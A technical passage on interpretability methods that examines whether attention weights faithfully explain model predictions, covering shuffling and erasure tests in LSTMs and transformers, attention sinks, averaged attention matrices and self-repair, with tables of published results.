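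### Heavily weighted words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the highest weight opposes the prediction. They removed that input and checked whether the model became less confident in its original prediction, as it should if the input had supported it. If the model became more confident, they counted a violation.

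The table shows the share of violations for attention weights alone and for weights multiplied by their gradients. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a mask. In VQA 2.0, which consists of questions about images, the inputs are regions of the image.

| Dataset | Attention alone | Attention × gradient |
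|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 31% | 2% |
| AG News | 28% | 3% |
| VQA 2.0 | 40% | 6% |

In one example, a Yelp review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classifies it as negative. Raw attention makes both phrases look like reasons for the prediction, although "good service" counts against it.

Some of these violations are probably milder than they sound. Removing a word and rescaling the remaining weights raises the log-odds of a positive prediction whenever the word's raw score is below L, even if that score is positive. "Film" in the example above would count as a violation, although it slightly favours the positive class. The test counts both words that oppose the prediction and words that support it less than the average.

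A tester who has the raw scores can tell these cases apart by the sign of α_t r_t. Recording the direction of each change when shuffling also helps, because TVD discards it. If many shuffles make the network more confident in its original prediction, the large weights were probably on words that didn't help that prediction much. With TVD alone, those shuffles would look like evidence that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction.

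### From sensitivity to faithfulness

A large change in a network's outputs after shuffling doesn't establish that its attention weights are more faithful, although Mohankumar and colleagues argue that it does for their modified LSTMs. In the example of "film" and "superb", the network is highly sensitive to shuffling but still ranks its words wrongly, and the network that attends to "A" would probably be sensitive too. Sensitivity is necessary for most uses of a heat map, because it rules out the possibility that the placement of the weights makes no difference, but it is not sufficient.

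Besides shuffling, they also erased hidden states in order of attention, and the modified networks changed their decisions much sooner than ordinary LSTMs did. This is better evidence because it concerns the states that get the most attention. But they compared the attention order only with a random one, and Serrano and Smith's results show that ordering by attention can beat a random order and still do much worse than ordering by gradient.

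For the single-text tasks, they also trained a generator to pick out a small set of words, called a rationale, from which the classifier could still predict the label. On average, the diversity LSTM gave these words 54% more attention than the ordinary LSTM did. However, the rationales differed in length, and a longer one would receive more attention even with uniform weights. The table shows the attention on the rationale divided by the share of the text it covers, so uniform weights would give a value of 1.

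| Dataset | Ordinary: attention on rationale | Share of text | Ratio | Diversity: attention on rationale | Share of text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.348 | 0.240 | 1.45 | 0.624 | 0.175 | 3.57 |
| IMDB | 0.472 | 0.217 | 2.18 | 0.761 | 0.169 | 4.50 |
| Anemia | 0.611 | 0.192 | 3.18 | 0.739 | 0.237 | 3.12 |
| Amazon | 0.346 | 0.162 | 2.14 | 0.396 | 0.240 | 1.65 |

The ratio improved a lot on SST and IMDB, and it also rose on the four datasets not in the table. It hardly changed on anaemia and fell on Amazon, although shuffling affects the modified network much more. So greater sensitivity to shuffling usually came with better-placed attention, but not always.

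Similarly, the correlation with gradients rose on 13 of the 14 datasets but fell on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51. Annotators still preferred the diversity LSTM's heat maps on 62% of the SNLI samples, so a heat map can become more convincing without agreeing better with other measures of what the model used.

To support the claim that a particular network's attention weights are faithful, a tester would need to show that the words with the most weight support the prediction, and that erasing words in order of weight changes the decision about as quickly as erasing them in the best alternative order. Shuffling should also still change predictions a lot when the output layer has trained with varied weights, so that the change can't be due to a mismatch between the shuffled weights and those the layer saw in training.

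Even then, the result would apply to hidden states. To extend it to the words printed in the heat map, the tester also has to delete those words and check that the prediction changes about as much. Low conicity doesn't guarantee that it will, because hidden states can point in very different directions and still contain information from neighbouring words.

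## Running the test on transformers

Transformers have many layers, each with many attention heads, and every head computes its own matrix of attention weights. Because no single attention layer feeds directly into a classifier, a tester has to choose which weights to shuffle, and the effect passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the prediction.

### From one row of weights to hundreds of matrices

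In each head, learned matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value vector. The head scores position j for position i by the dot product of i's query and j's key, then applies a softmax to each row of scores. If A_ij is the resulting weight and v_j the value vector at j, the head's output at position i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Each row of the matrix is a set of attention weights with its own query, and the weights average value vectors instead of hidden states. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied the text encoder BERT and other models whose smaller versions have 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 144 matrices, or 14,400 rows for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

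The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the hidden state it started from. A small feed-forward network then adds another vector. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the final state at a position as a sum over all L layers:

h^(L) = h^(0) + Σ_l (a^(l) + m^(l))

Here h^(0) is the token's embedding, a^(l) is what attention adds in layer l, and m^(l) is what the feed-forward network adds. This running sum is the residual path. If a tester shuffles attention weights in layer 5, what the first four layers added still reaches the output, but every later layer computes its contribution from an altered sum.

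The variance formula for a single attention layer still applies to each head's output. For any fixed direction u, u · o_i is a weighted average of the numbers u · v_j, so the formula gives its variance over shuffles. The formula doesn't give the change in the prediction, because the later layers are nonlinear.

### Choosing what to shuffle

The tester should shuffle the weights within each row of the attention matrix, after the softmax and before the multiplication by the value vectors. Moving weights between rows would make some rows sum to more than 1 and others to less. Many fast implementations never store the matrix, so the tester may have to switch to a slower one that does.

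Each row of the attention matrix can be shuffled in its own random order, or all rows can share one. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes "broadcast" heads, in which most positions attend to the same token, and local heads, whose weights cluster around the diagonal. A shared order moves the whole column of a broadcast head onto one other token, which is equivalent to giving each token another token's value vector. Separate orders scatter the column across the text. They are closer to the original test but destroy more structure.

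When shuffling several layers, the tester can let the network compute each layer's weights from states altered by shuffling in earlier layers, then shuffle those weights. Alternatively, the tester can store all the weights from an undisturbed run and shuffle those. Only the second method preserves the original weight values, as Jain and Wallace's procedure does.

Shuffling one head at a time gives the most specific result but the smallest effect, since the other heads and the residual path still work. Shuffling all heads in all layers at once has a large effect, but the tester can't tell which layers caused it. A sensible compromise is to shuffle each layer separately, then shuffle single heads in the layers that matter. In the last layer, only one row of attention weights per head affects the prediction, because the classifier or next-word predictor reads the state at a single position.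 In BERT, this is usually the position of [CLS], a special token at the start of the text.

Language models that generate text also have a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. In the following invented matrix, a dash marks a masked position.

| Row | Original weights on tokens 1 to 4 | A valid shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, –, –, – | 1, –, –, – |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, –, – | 0.2, 0.8, –, – |
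| 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, – | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, – |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 |

The first row can't change, because the first token can attend only to itself, always with a weight of 1. The token's hidden state therefore stays the same in every layer, even if the tester shuffles every head. The second row has 2 possible orders, the third 6 and the fourth 24, which gives 288 valid shuffles of the matrix.

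Ignoring the mask would be a serious error. If the tester shuffled all four entries of the second row, the weight of 0.8 would land on a later token half the time. Because the model predicts token 3 from that row, the shuffle could give it the answer and might improve its predictions. Early rows also look more stable than they are, as very short texts do, so it is best to leave them out or report results by position.

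### Shuffling BERT and a translation transformer

Vashishth and colleagues ran this test in 2019 on BERT models fine-tuned for tasks involving single texts and pairs of texts. They shuffled the attention weights in one layer, then in two, and so on, and plotted the accuracy. Shuffling substantially reduced performance even on single-text classification, which it had not done in their recurrent networks.

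They explain this by saying that self-attention scores each token with respect to another token, so their argument that single-text attention is only a gate doesn't apply. A simpler explanation is that shuffling also damages BERT's encoding of the text, because attention carries information between words. A recurrent classifier has already encoded the text when the tester shuffles its attention weights, so its hidden states stay intact.

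Cumulative shuffling also compounds the damage. If each shuffled layer preserved 90% of a useful signal, 12 layers would preserve only 28% of it. The BERT result therefore doesn't show that the placement of weights in any one layer matters more than it does in an LSTM. A fairer comparison would shuffle only the [CLS] row in the last layer, where one query averages over tokens that are already encoded, much as in the recurrent classifiers.

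Whether shuffling does harm therefore depends less on the number of input texts than on whether the information needed for the prediction can reach the output by a route that shuffling doesn't affect. The recurrent film-review classifiers had such a route in their encoder, but the recurrent question-answering networks apparently had none for the question. In a fully shuffled BERT, the only such route is the residual path, which carries each token's own embedding but little about how the tokens combine.

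For two-text tasks, Vashishth and colleagues joined the texts with a separator and gave BERT the result as one sequence. Shuffling then doesn't completely remove the second text, as it probably did in the recurrent networks, because random weights still mix some of it into every position. But it does change how much total weight goes from one text to the other. The tester can prevent this by shuffling separately within each text. *VAttnPO* (2026), a method for training vision-language models, uses a similar restriction. One of its controls shuffles a reference attention map over image or video patches without moving weight between the two kinds of input. (It shuffles the training target and not the model's own weights.)

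In a transformer trained on English–German translation, Vashishth and colleagues shuffled three kinds of attention: within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Shuffling did the most damage in the attention from decoder to encoder and in the first step of the decoder. They say that altering the weights in these places almost stops the flow of information from encoder to decoder.

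That makes sense for the links, which are the decoder's only access to the source sentence. It is less obvious for the decoder's own attention, which covers only the translation so far. Perhaps the decoder no longer tracks which source words it has already translated, and so attends to the wrong ones next.

### Attention sinks and the size of value vectors

A transformer head often puts most of its weight on the first token, called an attention sink, even if that token is only a start marker. The softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute at some position still has to put its weight somewhere.

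*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how this happens. A few entries in the sink token's hidden state become very large, sometimes in the thousands. Before the next attention block, the network rescales each token's state to a moderate size. Those few entries then dominate the sink's state, making it nearly the same vector whatever the text. Sink heads can then learn queries that lie close to the sink's key, which gives the sink a much higher score than other tokens.

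The weight on the sink has little effect because the sink's value vector is usually short. Across the models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the sink vector's median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that attending mainly to short value vectors makes the head's output small, so the residual path carries the hidden state on almost unchanged.

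Shuffling undoes this arrangement. Suppose a row has five tokens whose value vectors are at right angles to one another. The sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while each of the other four has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1. The head's output has a length of 0.13. Four in five shuffles move the 0.8 to an ordinary token, which increases the output's length to 0.80, about six times as long. In a row of 100 tokens, 99 in 100 shuffles would move the sink's weight to an ordinary token. The head then adds a large vector that comes mostly from one arbitrary token, and the later layers may never have received such an input in training.

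The usual erasure test has the same problem. If the tester erases the sink and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, each ordinary token gets a weight of 0.25 and the output's length rises from 0.13 to 0.5. Without rescaling, the length falls only to 0.10.

Sinks also distort averages over heads and layers. Dangal and Shakya measured how mean attention weight changes with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it appeared 3.7 times as high at 100 tokens as at 5. They exclude this result, which they attribute to the sink at the start of the text, because their sampling happened to hit the sink at that distance.

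### Holding the sink fixed

To find out whether the placement of the other weights matters, the tester can leave the sink's weight where it is and shuffle the rest. The algebra comes from *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), which treats the sink as an implicit gate. Let g_i be the weight that row i gives to the sink at position 1. Then

o_i = g_i v_1 + (1 − g_i) Σ_{j>1} β_ij v_j, where β_ij = A_ij / (1 − g_i)

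The β_ij are the weights on the ordinary tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. An ordinary shuffle changes both g_i and the β_ij. With the sink held fixed, only the β_ij change places. In the 4-by-4 matrix, the first column then stays fixed, so the second row can't change either, and only 12 of the 288 shuffles remain.

The tester should run both versions. If a full shuffle ruins the predictions but a shuffle with the sink fixed barely changes them, most of the damage came from overriding the gate. However, the effect with the sink fixed may be small because little weight is free to move. When g_i is 0.8, only a fifth of it is, so the tester should compare the effect with that of removing the ordinary tokens' contribution.

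Large attention weights do not reliably identify sinks. In vision-language models, some image patches attract a lot of attention without seeming informative. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured what these patches add to a head's output. In models whose layers all attend to the full input, the patches took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output, and removing them hardly changed its direction. In the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4, which cannot attend to the text's sink, the patches had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them greatly changed the output's direction.

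The tester should therefore multiply A_ij by the length of v_j and call a position a sink only if its weight is large and this product is small. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) makes the related point that high attention to an image does not by itself show that a model uses it. In BERT, the tester should run the same check on [CLS] and on [SEP], the token that separates or ends texts.

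Even a real sink may contribute something. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sinks tend to point against the other tokens, and that a head's output is shortest at a sink weight well below 1. In a simplified case, suppose the sink's value vector points exactly opposite to the average of the others and is a tenth as long. The two then cancel when the sink's weight g_i is about 0.91, and above that the output grows again in the opposite direction. In real heads the cancellation is only partial, since *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* finds only slightly negative cosines between sinks and other tokens.

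*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's value acts as a bias shared by all tokens, and reports that turning head outputs towards that value improved performance. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information. Shuffling the other weights while keeping the sink's fixed preserves the sink's contribution, so the test doesn't depend on whether that contribution is useful.

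Results by layer can also help. *ART* (2026) finds sinks mostly in the deeper layers of language models, while attention in the shallow layers is more evenly spread and some heads are close to uniform. A full shuffle may therefore do great damage in deep layers by overriding gates, but it does almost nothing in a nearly uniform head.

### Replacing attention with its average

Hassid and colleagues tested whether transformers need attention weights computed for each input. For every head, they averaged the attention matrices over many unlabelled texts and used the average for every input. They then froze the model and trained a small classifier on its hidden states. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks.

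When every attention matrix was replaced with a constant one, scores fell by 8% on average, relative to a classifier trained on the unaltered model. Replacing half of the matrices caused little or no loss, and sometimes a small gain. The researchers chose that half by first learning which heads depended least on the input. The better models lost more, which suggests that they rely more on input-specific attention, although six models are a small sample for establishing a trend.

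The table compares constant matrices in the smaller RoBERTa. "Zero" removes attention, and "distance only" is a fixed pattern whose weights decline with distance from the token.

| Task | Original | Average | Distance only | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
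| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The average drop of 8% hides large differences between tasks. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the score falls by a third. On sentiment, a model with no attention still scores 0.80, partly because the added classifier combines the tokens itself. Named entity recognition is more informative because it depends heavily on the neighbouring words. The average matrices preserve almost all the benefit of that context, while zero matrices lose it.

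Averaging changes attention weights much less than shuffling does because it keeps the patterns a head shows on most texts. About 90% of the constant matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP]. A head that always attends to the previous word would have nearly the same matrix after averaging, but in a row of 100 tokens a shuffle would keep the large weight on that word only 1% of the time. Averaging also preserves attention sinks such as [CLS] and [SEP].

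The classifier on top could also adapt, which reduces the mismatch between the altered weights and a network trained on the originals. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights without retraining, so their large losses don't contradict the 8%. A head may need its weights to follow a regular pattern, but not a new one for each text.

### Unchanged predictions that mislead

Shuffling may leave a prediction unchanged even though the original weights contributed to it. One possible reason is that different weights can give the same head output. Suppose a head's value vectors have one dimension and four tokens have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Weights of 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 give an output of 2.5, and so do the shuffled weights 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Heat maps of the two sets of weights would highlight different tokens, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases.

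*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2019) shows that once a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions, the head's attention weights cannot be identified from its output. The head dimension is usually the model's width divided by the number of heads, which is 768/12, or 64, in the smaller BERT. For a text of 512 tokens, this leaves at least 447 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, even though they must still sum to 1. The same is true of recurrent classifiers, but only for much longer texts.

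A random shuffle will almost never leave the head's output o_i exactly the same, but it can change the weights a lot and o_i only a little, so it is worth recording the change in o_i too. If o_i barely changes, an unchanged prediction isn't evidence that the later layers ignore the head.

A second possibility is that the head's output does change but later layers compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. For example, another head may supply the information that the shuffled head no longer provides. The unchanged prediction then shows that the model can do without the original weights, but the model may still have used them in the undisturbed run.

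The tester can detect this using the residual sum. The tester stores every layer's contribution from an undisturbed run, then shuffles the attention weights in layer 5 while holding the later layers' contributions at their stored values. If the log-odds fall by 2.0 in this run but by only 0.3 when the later layers can respond, those layers have made up for 1.7. The tester also needs to hold the final rescaling factor at its stored value, because changing one contribution alters the length of the state and so rescales all the others. When Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from the input, such indirect effects were small in the two models they plot.

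Shuffling every layer leaves less of the network intact to compensate, but it also pushes the model's internal states much further from those that occurred in training. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes a similar limit of cutting attention links, which measures how much a model degrades without a path but not whether it normally uses that path. The paper instead replaces hidden states with those from a different input that the model also handles correctly. A tester could do the same with attention matrices, taking them from another text of equal length. These would usually keep the sinks in place and contain weights that the model itself produces.

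Research on pruning shows that a model's accuracy may depend little on whole attention layers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five language models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. With eight layers removed, Llama-2 answered 74.2% of the easier science questions correctly, down from 76.3%. Removing a single layer raised its accuracy on film-review snippets from 62.3% to 78.0%.

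Across the five models, confidence often matched accuracy less closely, and explanations from two standard methods that score input words often became less faithful. These changes sometimes occurred while accuracy stayed the same. A tester who shuffles a layer and looks only at accuracy could miss comparable changes.

Removing a layer is also a useful check alongside shuffling its attention weights, because removal takes away the layer's normal contribution without adding a wrong one. If a model still predicts well without the layer but fails when the tester shuffles its weights, the failure comes from the wrong contribution rather than the loss of the normal one.

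### Interventions on current models

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shuffled one ingredient of the attention weights, the lengths of the key vectors. It swapped these lengths between texts at the same position and kept the vectors' directions. In a standard model with 190 million parameters, this raised the prediction loss by 0.188, which makes perplexity about 21% higher. In a model that normalises its keys, the loss rose by only 0.00012. The second model is a helpful control because the length of its keys should carry almost no information. A shuffle of attention weights would benefit from a similar case in which the true effect is known to be zero.

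It can be hard to know how far the weights have moved. Dangal and Shakya, for example, tried to draw more attention to function words by adding up to 2.0 to their scores before the softmax, in every head and layer. Adding 2.0 multiplies a word's weight by about 7.4 relative to the unchanged words. If function words started with 30% of a row, they should end with 76%, a far larger increase than the reported 16% to 24%.

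One possible reason is that the measurement included other words. The starting value given for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is the same as the mean weight on all words five positions back in the paper's first experiment. If so, the intervention was stronger than it looks, and the unchanged behaviour of GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B would be better evidence that these models don't depend on such weights. OPT-1.3B's performance did change, improving by 2.8 points at a distance of 15 tokens and worsening by 1.5 points at 40, though neither change is visible in the average, which is near zero.

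A measure that keeps the direction of change would help with such cases. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) takes two versions of a sentence's beginning and ranks every word in the vocabulary by how much more surprising it is after one than after the other. It then ranks the words by how much an intervention on attention raises or lowers their surprisal, and correlates the two rankings. A high correlation means that the intervention shifts the predictions in much the same way as changing the sentence does.

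Chlenski and colleagues compared attention with the effect of deleting sentences from yes-or-no questions and their passages. Across five open models, attention averaged over heads was very similar between models, with a median r² of 0.90. Deletion effects were less similar, with a median r² of 0.40. One model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects (median r² of 0.005).

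Part of that gap comes from the choice of measure. Attention is never negative, but deleting a sentence can push the answer towards yes or no. Even if attention tracked the size of every effect perfectly, the positive and negative effects could cancel out in the correlation. Comparing attention with the absolute size of the effects would be fairer.

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a shuffle in a current model. They studied vision-language models that generate "latent tokens", vectors with no text, before answering a question about an image. They took questions that a model answered correctly only with these tokens, removed the tokens, and redistributed the model's attention over the image while it answered, keeping the total the same. The new distribution followed the pattern the model had used at the latent tokens, an equally concentrated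 pattern at random places, or the location of the object the question was about.

| Model | Questions | Correct with model's own pattern | Correct with random pattern | Correct with target location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The model's own pattern did only 3 to 6 points better than the random one, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. As Guo and colleagues say, this doesn't prove the patterns are equivalent. For MVH-SFT, the interval runs from −6 to +16 points, so a considerable advantage remains possible.

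Chance could also explain the recovery with random patterns. The set contained only questions that the model got wrong without the latent tokens. If a question has four options and an intervention makes the model switch to one of the other three at random, it will be right a third of the time, which is about what the random patterns achieved. Adding a condition with random but widely spread attention would show whether concentrating attention helps or whether any disturbance would have corrected as many answers.
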